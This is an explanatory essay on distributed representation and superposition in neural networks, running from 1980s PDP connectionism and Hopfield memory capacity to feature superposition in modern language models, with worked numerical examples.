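# Distributed representation in neural networks and the idea of an integrated system

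## Connectionist networks and the claims made for them

A neural network is a system of many simple computing elements that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Connectionism is the view that perception, memory and language arise from the activity of such networks. It grew into a large research programme in the 1980s, when most cognitive scientists pictured the mind as a program that applies explicit rules to stored symbols. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) wrote the programme's best-known statement, the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, with a number of psychologists, physicists, computer scientists and neuroscientists. They called themselves the PDP group, after their name for the kind of model they studied. The group's central claim about memory was that a network does not store each piece of knowledge in a separate place.

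### How a small network works

Each element, or unit, has an activation, which is just a number. The connection from unit j to unit i has a weight, wᵢⱼ. A positive weight means that activity in j pushes i up, and a negative one means that it pushes i down. To find the net input to unit i, multiply the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, and add up the products:

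netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

In the simplest networks, this sum is the unit's new activation. More often, the network applies a function to the sum, such as a threshold or an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. An activation vector lists the activations of a group of units at one moment, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton give an example small enough to check by hand in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the 1986 volumes. Four units represent the sight of an object and four represent its smell. Every sight unit connects to every smell unit, so there are sixteen weights. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). The sight of a steak is (−1, +1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, +1, +1, −1). To store the rose, each weight is set to a quarter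 of the product of the activations of the two units it connects. The steak's weights are calculated the same way and added to the rose's.

| Smell unit | Weights for the rose alone | Weights for the steak alone | Weights for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0, +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | −0.5, +0.5, 0, 0 |
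| 3 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | +0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 |

When the combined network receives the visual pattern for the rose, smell unit 1 gets (0.5 × −1) + (−0.5 × 1) = −1, which is correct. The other three units are also correct, as are all four for the steak. Yet no weight in the last column represents the rose alone. Eight of the weights are zero because the contributions from the rose and the steak cancel out, and each of the other eight gets half its value from the rose and half from the steak. The network also works with incomplete input. If the third element of the rose pattern is set to zero, the output is (−0.5, −1, +0.5, +1), with every sign still correct.

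The example is a little too neat. It works because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated: multiply them element by element and the products sum to zero. With correlated patterns this way of setting weights (the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb) lets one item corrupt another. The PDP group therefore relied mostly on learning by error correction. The network produces an output, a teaching signal supplies the target tᵢ for each output unit, and each weight changes by

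Δwᵢⱼ = η (tᵢ − aᵢ) aⱼ

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the output is right, nothing changes. If it is too low, the weights from the active inputs go up a little. Training is many thousands of such nudges.

Most networks also arrange their units in layers, with hidden units between input and output that have no direct contact with the world outside the network. In a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's volumes, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski describe a task that requires hidden units. The input is a row of eight units plus a second row that copies the first, shifted one place left, one place right or not at all, and the network has to identify the shift. Only combinations of active units across the two rows give any clue to the answer. After training, 19 of the 24 hidden units had become sensible-looking detectors, many of them for such combinations,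 without being told what to detect. The other five did almost nothing. Hinton and Sejnowski used their own learning procedure, but the method that became standard is back-propagation. Rogers and McClelland (2014) explain in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* that back-propagation passes the error signal backward through the connections to work out which direction of change in each weight, including the weights into hidden units, would reduce the error.

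### What the network knows and what it is doing now

Two different things in a network can count as representing something, and much confusion comes from running them together. The activations are what the network represents at this moment. They change with each input. The weights are what it has learned, and they stay put while the network is in use. In the rose example, when all the sight units are at zero, neither smell exists anywhere in the system. There are only sixteen numbers from which the network can produce either smell when the right input comes along. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, draw the contrast with a computer's memory, which keeps each item at an address. In a network of this type, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere", and since each weight helps to store many patterns, it makes no sense to ask where one of them is.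 (The philosopher Tim van Gelder later gave this idea a much stricter definition.)

The PDP group thought this arrangement had several advantages. The main one is generalization, which needs no separate procedure. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights leading out of the units active for *chimpanzee*. The pattern for *gorilla* uses many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions, though it was taught nothing about gorillas. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the weights from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions ends up attached to whatever is peculiar to chimpanzees.

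The spread of effects that produces generalization does harm when the items are unrelated. Hinton and colleagues call this interference. Giving every item a pattern uncorrelated with the rest eliminates both interference and generalization. Another supposed benefit was resistance to damage. McClelland and colleagues expected performance to decline gradually as a network loses units or connections.

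These benefits are limited evidence of how a given system stores things. Hinton and colleagues concede that certain networks with one unit per item share several of the same benefits, because activation spreads from an item's unit to the units of similar items. A system that generalizes well therefore may or may not keep its knowledge superposed.

### The past-tense model

The PDP group's most famous demonstration concerns English verbs. Most verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, but some of the most common do not. Steven Pinker and colleagues, as McClelland and Patterson summarize their position in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, hold that speakers have two mechanisms, a rule for the regular verbs and a memorized list for the others. This implies that damage could disable the rule without affecting the list. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English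 Verbs*, set out to show that a single mechanism could handle both kinds of verb.

The network has 460 input units for the sound of a verb's root and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. There are no hidden units, and every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all zero at the start. Each unit stands for a run of three sound properties, for example a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. Each verb turns on many units, and verbs that sound alike share many of them. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. Then they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 passes through all 420.

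At first the regular and irregular verbs improved together. When many regular verbs were added, the network began making mistakes on irregular verbs it had previously got right, and from about pass 11 to pass 30 forms like *gived* were stronger overall than the correct ones. The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children go through a similar dip. Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 new verbs, and it got over 90 percent of the sound features right. Among the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was a clear candidate for 60. The network also produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, based on similar verbs in its training, but one of its answers for *mail* was *membled*.

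The model is open to attack as a theory of how children learn the past tense. The dip is due in good part to the sudden jump from 10 verbs to 420, and Rumelhart and McClelland admit that their schedule exaggerates how abruptly a child's input changes. They also designed the sound features by hand so that useful generalizations would come easily. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the argument over the model, though they thought its core ideas had spread widely in the study of language. For the question of storage, the important result is that one matrix ended up handling both *walked* and *went*, and the dip hardly matters.

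Rumelhart and McClelland built a miniature version, with eight input units and eight output units, that makes it easier to see how the model does this. Each input pattern turns on three units: one from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Seventeen of the eighteen possible input patterns follow the rule, and the exception, 1-4-7, stays unchanged.

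Training began with the exception and a single regular case, 2-5-8. These two have no active input in common, and the learning rule changes only weights from active inputs, so at this stage the network learned them using entirely different weights. After twenty rounds, each output unit was correct close to 90 percent of the time. Training then expanded to all eighteen cases, and within ten rounds the network was treating the exception as regular. After forty rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and it took 500 to get it right nearly always. By then the weights from inputs 1 and 4 pushed output 7 strongly up and output 8 strongly down. But 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, which are regular, each use one of those inputs, so other weights had to change to compensate.

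Rumelhart and McClelland consider a natural way to identify which part of the final matrix stores the exception, which is to take the weights the network needs with the exception in its training set and subtract the weights it needs without it. But the difference depends on what else the network has to store. It takes one form when the exception is stored with one unrelated item and quite another when it is stored with seventeen regular cases, which is why the early learning did not survive. They conclude that the full model does not represent the irregular verbs "in any separable way". The argument establishes that an item's share of the weights varies with what else the network has stored. It does not establish whether some cleverer method than subtraction could divide up a particular finished matrix.

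### Modules, and a modern network

Hinton and colleagues accept the extensive neurological evidence that different regions of the brain do different things, and they anticipated that their account might be misread as denying it. They argue that a system needs separate modules to represent quite different kinds of thing at once, and that distributed representations occur within these modules. They describe this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images might have one module and sentence structures another, while two different images would be two patterns in the same module.

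They also had a practical reason. A single pool of units can't easily hold *chimpanzee* and *onion* at the same time if each is a pattern over the whole pool. So they use one pool for whoever does the liking and another for whatever is liked. Any animal or vegetable can appear in either pool, and only the role has a fixed place. The past-tense model also has parts in this sense, with an input pool, an output pool and a separate decoding network that turns features back into sounds. The 1986 claim was therefore about what happens within a part, not about whether a whole brain or network has parts. Rogers and McClelland later put more stress on interaction between regions. They describe a single percept as a pattern across several brain areas, with influence generally running in both directions, which makes those areas less self-contained than the word "module" suggests.

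Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation vector, often thousands of numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. These relevance scores are activations in the sense used here, since they change with every input. The feedforward block is a network of the older type, with a layer of hidden units. It processes each token separately and also adds its result to the token's vector. Because every block reads from and adds to this same vector, blocks in distant layers can affect each other. After the last layer, the model converts the vector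 into probabilities for the next token.

Such a model has many visible parts, and it has learned an enormous number of things with one set of weights. It again raises a question the PDP group left open, which is whether a network that superposes its knowledge must also be an integrated system, one where the organization of the whole helps to determine what each part does. The alternative is that a network can share its weights among everything it has learned and still be divided into parts that each do a separate job.

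## What "distributed" can mean

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues defined a distributed representation as one in which each item activates a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. An arrangement can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, and researchers soon used "distributed" for several quite different arrangements. In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed these uses to find out which of them, if any, identifies a kind of representation that older theories of mind did not already have. The psychologist Michael Dawson goes through the survey in *Local versus Distributed Representations*, part of a cognitive science textbook on LibreTexts.

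### Four senses of the word

A representation is *extended* if it uses many units for each item. Extension alone is no evidence of an integrated system. Suppose each animal has ten units that no other animal uses, one for its shape, one for its call and so on. Each animal's representation is extended, but you could delete the ten units for *gorilla* without affecting *chimpanzee*. Extension does give some resistance to damage, since losing one of the ten units leaves the rest of the animal's representation intact.

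A representation is *coarse-coded* if each unit responds to a wide range of values, and the ranges of different units overlap. Hinton and colleagues work out what this gains. Suppose 100 units have to represent the position of a dot on a square. With one unit per cell they make a grid of ten by ten, so a dot that crosses the square passes through only ten distinguishable positions. Now give each unit a circular zone instead, with the centres scattered at random and a radius of one tenth of the square's side. The dot enters every zone whose centre lies within one radius of its path, which is about 20 of them, and the set of active units changes each time it enters or leaves a zone. That makes about 40 changes. For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions,

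accuracy ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

whereas the grid's accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. Larger, vaguer zones locate the dot better. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32.

The gain disappears when many dots are close together, because different combinations of dots can then activate the same zones. Coarse coding also suits only tasks where neighbouring positions need similar responses, because those positions activate nearly the same units. Positions more than a zone's diameter apart share no units, so only the representations of nearby positions are superposed.

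Two items are *superposed* if the same resources represent both. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), also gives a stricter definition, which requires a single point in the space of possible representations to stand for many contents at the same time. The sixteen weights for the rose and the steak meet even this definition, because together they are one point in a sixteen-dimensional space, and that point stores both smells. A single weight can also superpose items, even though one number is not extended over anything. The connection from the third sight unit to the first smell unit is +0.5, with +0.25 from the rose and +0.25 from the steak.

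Van Gelder's later reference article, *Distributed vs. local representation*, also lists *equipotentiality*, which means that each portion of the resources carries the whole item. The usual example is a hologram, because a piece cut from one still shows the entire scene, though less sharply. The rose-and-steak weights are not equipotential, because the four weights into the first smell unit determine only one element of each smell. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described holographic storage and one neuron per concept as the two traditional extremes, but a representation can share features with both. Fifty duplicate units that all switch on only for *gorilla* would be equipotential, because each carries the whole item, and also local, because none helps to represent any other item. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*,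 point out that most theories with dedicated units do assume such duplicates.

### The case for superposition

Extension and coarse coding do not separate connectionist representations from older ones. Defenders of mental imagery think an image is extended over a region of cortex that works like a map, yet images are among the most classical representations. A Venn diagram uses coarse coding, since it locates an item by intersecting broad, overlapping regions, and Dawson notes that some psychologists have modelled ordinary logical reasoning in a similar way. Superposition separates the two groups better, because a picture has a different patch for each part of the scene and a sentence has different words for the things it mentions. Van Gelder argued that superposition excludes many kinds of representation while still covering nearly all the standard examples of distribution, from brains and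 connectionist networks to holograms.

One difficulty is that superposition comes in degrees. Two items may share all, some or none of their resources, and the number of items per resource also varies. A Hopfield network, a type of memory in which every unit connects to every other, can hold fewer than one distinct memory for every five units.

Whether a network superposes patterns also depends on what counts as a resource. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature past-tense network at first kept its two patterns in different weights of one matrix, so they were superposed if the resource is the matrix but not if it is the individual weight.

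Dawson's most awkward objection is that van Gelder's definition includes feature lists, the kind of theory it was supposed to exclude. In a classical semantic network, *robin* and *canary* both link to *has wings*. The same element helps to represent both birds, so their representations count as superposed.

Plaut and McClelland insist that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. Their example is the interactive activation model of reading, which has a layer of units for letters in particular positions and above it a layer of units for words. The letter layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Similarly, a feature list that is superposed relative to birds is local relative to features. The interesting claim about a trained network is then that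 its code is not local relative to any set of simpler things. This has to be established by looking inside the network and failing to find such a set, not by definition. Van Gelder himself later allowed that definitions based on how items correspond to resources might be misguided, and that the essence of the category might lie elsewhere.

He had also drawn a bolder conclusion from superposition, that distributed representations are inherently non-symbolic. In a classical symbol system, the expression for *John loves Mary* contains a separate token for John, which a process can find and copy without using the rest of the expression. In a fully superposed state, any part that represents John also represents everything else in the state. On this argument, a truly distributed network cannot even implement a classical symbol system. Hinton and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view, presenting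 distributed representations as a way to build semantic networks and rule systems out of parallel hardware, with useful new properties. The disagreement depends on whether a constituent must be physically present as a separate token or only has to be recoverable. Tensor products, a method of encoding a structured expression in one pattern, later gave the two sides a concrete case to argue about.

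Andy Clark, another philosopher, shifted the focus from single representations to whole systems of them. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), he concedes that classical programs can also break concepts into fine features, and that some learn statistically, such as ID3, which builds decision trees from examples. Looking only at how a system solves its present task may therefore reveal no difference between classical and connectionist systems. Clark expects the difference to appear while the system is learning, and when it later learns something else. I think this is a better test than van Gelder's definition alone, but it requires an experiment for each system.

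Adding *penguin* to a feature list doesn't change the entry for *robin*, but training the miniature past-tense network on another sixteen regular patterns made it lose an exception it had already learned.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised four small codes for coloured shapes. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Anthropic, reinterpreted them in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023). In this example, four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, and each unit is either on or off.

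The local code has sixteen units, one per object. It is wasteful but very flexible. A red circle and a blue square can be present together without confusion, and a later unit can respond to any set of objects because each object has its own weight. Adding up the four units for red objects also gives a readout of "red", though Olah doubts that this code really has a feature for red. Being able to extract a property from a network does not prove that the network represents it separately.

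Thorpe's semi-local code has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red circle turns on two of them. Some of the flexibility has gone. Suppose a later unit should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. If b, w, c and t are its weights from black, white, circle and triangle, and θ is its threshold, it needs

b + c > θ and w + t > θ, but b + t < θ and w + c < θ

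Adding the first pair of inequalities gives b + c + w + t > 2θ, and adding the second gives b + c + w + t < 2θ, so no weights will work. Hinton and colleagues had made the same argument about positions on a plane. They treat this limitation as one side of the binding problem, in which a code fails to specify what goes with what. The other side appears when two objects are present. A red circle with a blue square turns on the same four units as a blue circle with a red square.

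The highly distributed code needs only four units, because four units have sixteen on-off patterns, one for each object. A single threshold unit can pick out any of the 65,536 possible sets of objects with the local code, but only 1,882 of them with the highly distributed code.

Thorpe's names suggest a scale that runs from local to distributed, whereas Olah sees two separate strategies. The eight-unit code relies on *composition*, building each object out of features that have their own representations. The four-unit code relies on *superposition*, representing more items than it has units by having them share units. The strategies trade off against each other because m on-off units have only 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the code needs 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, n can be as large as 2ᵐ. Twenty units can therefore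 represent either 20 features that combine freely or about a million items that occur only one at a time.

In between, the limit depends on how many features occur together. If at most two out of n are ever present, the number of combinations is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, and twenty units have enough patterns for 1,447 features. This only counts patterns, and a network also needs a non-linear step, such as a threshold, to recover the features. But the count explains how the strategies can mix when features are rare. They mix in Thorpe's remaining code, the semi-distributed one, where units A and B together mean *green* and units D and E together mean *square*. *Toy Models of Superposition*, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that small trained networks also begin to overlap features once the features become rare.

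Olah's distinction between composition and superposition matters for older claims about distributed representation, which often listed both generalization and extra capacity as benefits. Composition helps a network generalize. Because red has its own representation, what the network learns about red things carries over to a red triangle it has never seen. Extra capacity comes from superposition, which generally decreases as composition increases.

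### Mixed units without superposition

A unit that responds to several unrelated things looks like a sign of superposition, but it need not be one. Take two features with strengths x and y, and two units with activations

a₁ = (x + y)/√2 and a₂ = (x − y)/√2

Both units respond to both features, yet (a₁ + a₂)/√2 gives back x exactly, and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 gives back y. The two features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one unit per feature. This is impossible with three features in the same two dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular to each other, so reading one feature picks up some of another.

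Olah sets the rotated case aside as trivial, but it can mislead anyone who studies networks one unit at a time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists it among three ways units can respond to several features without superposition. The other two involve features that do not correspond to directions, and compositional codes that have no separate features. The rotated case also shows why it matters what counts as a resource, since the rotated features share units completely but share no directions.

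A popular test for distribution is whether a unit has a meaning by itself. Thorpe wrote in 1995 that under distributed coding one cannot interpret a unit without knowing the state of the others. In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) says the only difference between local and distributed codes is that a local unit has a meaning by itself. This test also fails here, because the rotated units have no clear meaning by themselves even though the system they belong to consists of two independent features.

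### The defence of dedicated units

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that the brain may have dedicated neurons for familiar words, faces and objects, citing neurons that respond very selectively. Plaut and McClelland replied that such selectivity proves little. In one experiment, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27, but no one knows how it would have responded to other faces. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. Plaut and McClelland also cite an estimate that each familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, or some two million neurons per item. Each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different items.

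They are also unsure what "one thing" could mean. Toast varies with the bread, the toasting and what someone has spread on it. Wherever a theorist stops adding units for finer varieties, a single unit will still cover some difference that matters in some situation. If the theorist instead gives every slice its own unit and recognition draws on all of them, the knowledge used to recognize toast lies in the connections of a great many units, and the theory is no longer local.

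They also object that Bowers conflates activity with knowledge. In the interactive activation model, the input *blur* activates the unit for *blur* and partly activates the unit for *blue*, so the activity spreads over several word units. But the knowledge that *time* is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, and if that unit is removed, the model no longer recognizes the word. Recordings of activity alone therefore cannot show how a system stores what it knows.

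Bowers turned to artificial networks, where researchers can inspect every unit. His argument relies on what he and others call the superposition catastrophe. If 1100 stands for a red circle and 0011 for a blue square in the four-unit code for coloured shapes, showing both at once produces 1111, which is the code for some third object. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), by Bowers and colleagues, proposes that units become selective because this prevents such blends. The team trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into the network at the next step, as models of short-term memory. The networks learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time, but learned units for particular items when they had to recall sequences and so keep several items active together.

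This is good evidence that distributed codes are not built into such networks. It counts less against Plaut and McClelland, who had already denied that their approach requires any particular sort of code. They expected dense patterns in tasks where similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser ones in tasks like face recognition, where similar inputs need different outputs. A network that develops selective units because its task favors them fits that view quite well. The evidence counts more against the stronger claim that *all* knowledge in these networks is distributed. Bowers attributes that claim to their approach, but they deny holding it.

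More recent evidence comes from much larger networks. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, cites dozens of studies that found highly selective units. Some of the networks were trained on one item at a time, so the need to keep several items active cannot be the whole explanation for selectivity. Some of these studies start with an image of random noise and alter it step by step to activate a chosen unit more strongly. If the result looks like a recognizable object, the unit presumably responds to that kind of object. Most of the recognizable images come from output units, where selectivity is expected because training assigns each unit a category. Selectivity in hidden units is more informative, but researchers disagree about what those units do. Some have concluded that highly selective units are unimportant or even harmful to a network's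 performance, and others that they matter for only a few categories. A hidden unit may respond only to dogs while the network recognizes dogs mostly by other means, so researchers have to remove the unit to determine how much the network relies on it.

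## Sharing weights and sharing activations

In connectionist work of the 1980s, superposition usually meant that one set of weights stores many learned associations. In research on language models since 2022, it usually means that one activation vector represents more features than it has dimensions. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the algebra of interference is almost the same in both.

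### Two associations in one matrix

The rose-and-steak network is an example of a linear associator. Suppose an input vector x should produce an output vector y. Set the weight from input unit j to output unit i to yᵢxⱼ, which gives the matrix y xᵀ. When x arrives, the output is y multiplied by x · x, the sum of the squares of the input's elements. If x has length 1, the output is exactly y. (Dividing by four did this job for the rose.) To store several associations, add up their matrices:

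W = Σₛ yₛ xₛᵀ

When one of the inputs, xₜ, arrives, the output is

W xₜ = yₜ + Σₛ≠ₜ (xₛ · xₜ) yₛ

The sum on the right is the crosstalk. Every other association adds its own output, scaled by how much its input overlaps with the current input. Perpendicular inputs have zero overlap, so they cause no crosstalk.

A matrix of four weights stores two associations. The target is (2, 1) for the first input and (−1, 3) for the second. Only the second input differs between the two columns.

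| | Perpendicular inputs | Overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First input | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second input | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Combined weights, by row | (0.4, 2.2) and (3, −1) | (0.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 0.8) |
| Output for the first input | (2, 1) | (1.4, 2.8) |
| Output for the second input | (−1, 3) | (0.2, 3.6) |

In the right-hand column, the inputs overlap by 0.6, so the first output is wrong by 0.6 × (−1, 3) and the second by 0.6 × (2, 1).

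Crosstalk depends on the storage rule as well as the inputs. A matrix with rows (−1, 3.25) and (3, −1) gives both correct outputs for the overlapping inputs, and learning by error correction would find it. But this changes the first association's share of the weights. Under the simple rule, that share has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8). In the corrected matrix, it has to give (2, 1) for the first input and zero for the second, so its rows become (0, 2.5) and (0, 1.25). The first association is the same, but its share now depends on the other association stored with it. Rumelhart and McClelland found the same dependence in their miniature past-tense network, but here anyone who knows both inputs can still calculate each share exactly.

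The number of input units limits how many arbitrary associations a linear network can learn, whatever learning rule it uses. With two input units, any third input pattern is a weighted sum of the first two, so once the network has learned to associate outputs with those two, its response to the third is fixed.

### A memory made of superposed traces

In the early 1980s, psychologists disagreed about whether memory stores abstractions, such as a typical dog, or a record of every dog a person has met. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) proposed that each experience leaves a trace by slightly changing many weights, and that these traces merge in storage.

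Their model is a module in which every unit connects to every other. Each unit gets external input from outside the module and internal input from the other units. After the activity settles, the module learns by error correction, adjusting its weights so that each unit's internal input better matches its external input. The module gradually learns to rebuild a whole pattern from part of it.

An eight-unit module learned one pattern in ten presentations and then a second, perpendicular one. Its final weights were the sum of the weights for each pattern alone, and it responded to the first pattern as strongly as before. When a module stores a single pattern, pushing any one unit in the right direction retrieves the whole pattern, but as it stores more patterns, it generally takes a larger fragment of a pattern to retrieve the rest.

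Similar patterns are a harder test. McClelland and Rumelhart trained a module of 24 units on the names and appearances of a dog, a cat and a bagel. The dog and the cat looked alike (a correlation of 0.5), and every presentation was a slightly distorted copy. After fifty rounds, each name retrieved the right appearance and vice versa, and the cat showed no visible contamination from the dog. The module had more trouble with the two early in training, and even at the end a fragment common to both produced a blend. In another run, the module learned a typical dog and two particular dogs, Rover and Fido. Rover differed from the typical dog in one visual element, and the weights from that element to the units that distinguished Rover's name became quite strong.

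Individual weights in such a module are hard to interpret because the size of each one depends on what the other units can predict. If only one unit predicts the activity of another, the weight between them grows large, but if many units predict it equally well, the prediction is spread across them and each weight stays small.

The model can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if each unit's external input is a weighted sum of the other units' activations. Whether real experiences meet this condition depends on how earlier stages of processing encode them, which the simulations did not test because McClelland and Rumelhart supplied the patterns themselves. The simulations show that a network can store similar items in the same weights and still keep them distinct, but not that human memory works this way.

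### The capacity of a Hopfield network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) estimates how many items one kind of network can store. The network has N on-off neurons, each connected to all the others. Each neuron's state is written as +1 if it is active and −1 if it is inactive. Storing a pattern adds the product of each pair of neurons' values to the weight between them. This is the linear associator's rule with each pattern as its own target. During recall, the neurons update one at a time at random moments, switching on if their weighted input is positive and off if it is negative. A network that starts close to a stored pattern usually settles into it.

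When a network of N neurons recalls one of n random stored states, the other n − 1 act as noise. For any one neuron, the recalled state contributes an input of size N/2, and the others contribute noise of typical size √((n − 1)N/2). With 100 neurons and ten states, the signal is 50 and the noise is about 21, so the chance of an error in a given neuron is about 0.9 percent. The calculation predicts that 40 percent of the states will have no errors, while in Hopfield's simulation 60 percent had none.

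When a Hopfield network of 100 neurons stored five states, they were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half changed into a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N states for a network of N neurons, beyond which errors become severe. Secondary accounts, including the review *Neural networks* (2023), often give 0.14N. The limit is lower for exact recall: *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) gives N/(2 log N) if most stored states must be recalled perfectly, and N/(4 log N) if all of them must. For a million neurons, that is around 36,000 and 18,000 states, compared with 150,000 by Hopfield's looser standard.

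Past its capacity, the network loses all its memories, not just the new ones, unless it has some way to forget. Hopfield suggested capping the weights, for example at ±3, so that the network keeps recent states and loses old ones.

Hopfield also compared his network with linear ones. If a linear associator receives a cue made of 60 percent of one input and 40 percent of another, it outputs the same mixture of the two targets. Hopfield's network will most likely settle on the first item, because its neurons have thresholds. A non-linear step can reduce interference between items stored in the same weights, and it has a similar effect on features that share an activation vector.

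### More features than dimensions

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to studies of word embeddings, which give each word a vector. The vector for *tie*, for example, is roughly a sum of more basic directions, and the most important ones lie close to words about clothing and about competition records. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites this as early evidence for the idea.

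An older definition overlaps with this one. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace feature superposition to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 called a representation superpositional if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. They added a vision network's activations for an image of an elephant to its activations for an image of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for an image that contained both. Smolensky's definition also concerns activations, but it doesn't require more features than dimensions.

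The standard model can be written in one line. Let f list the values of n features, most of them zero on any given input, and let h be an activation vector with only d dimensions, where d is smaller than n. Then

h = W f = Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ

Here the columns w₁ … wₙ of W are the directions of the features in activation space. The simplest way to read feature i is to multiply h by wᵢ. If each direction has length 1, the result is

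wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

This is the crosstalk formula again, with feature directions in place of stored inputs. The important difference is the factor fⱼ, which means that a feature absent from the current input contributes no interference, however much its direction overlaps with the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest example. Two features share a single dimension, each is independently present with probability p, and h = f₁ − f₂. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. Now read the features with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The estimate of f₁ is ReLU(h), and that of f₂ is ReLU(−h). Both are correct when one feature or neither is present. They fail only when both are present, because h is then zero and the decoder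 reports that neither is there. That happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the unexplained fraction is

p² / p(1 − p) = p / (1 − p)

or about 1 percent when p is 0.01. Making the features rarer brings it as close to zero as you like.

A linear decoder does not benefit when features are rare. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), half of it from each feature, so a linear estimate can explain at most half the variance of either one, whatever the value of p. When f₂ is present alone, the linear estimate of f₁ falls, and this interference becomes rarer at the same rate as the signal. The ReLU removes this error, leaving only the error that occurs when both features are present. Sharing the dimension and using a ReLU has an expected squared error of 2p², compared with p for giving the dimension to f₁ alone and always guessing that f₂ is absent. Sharing is therefore better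 whenever p is below one half.

Different inputs can produce the same h, and no decoder can then tell them apart from h alone. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0). If colours are limited to at most two of the three primaries, each remaining colour has its own point, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white.

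*Toy Models of Superposition* showed in 2022 that training can find such arrangements. Its small networks had to squeeze a list of features through a narrower layer and reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where b is a constant for each feature. As Shi and colleagues recount, the trained networks gave some features a dimension each, made others share, and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and how important the features were. In two or three dimensions the shared directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A feature's share of a dimension can be measured as

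‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

which comes to 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. These shapes depend on the set-up. A related model with a quadratic loss favours one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU networks form small polygons. In both cases the experimenters chose the features and knew them in advance, which nobody can do for a language model.

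### How wide the layer has to be

The two-feature example does not show how the necessary width grows when many features are active together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered a single linear decoder that must recover every feature to within an error ε, for every possible set of k active features. They proved that the width must grow almost as fast as the square of k.

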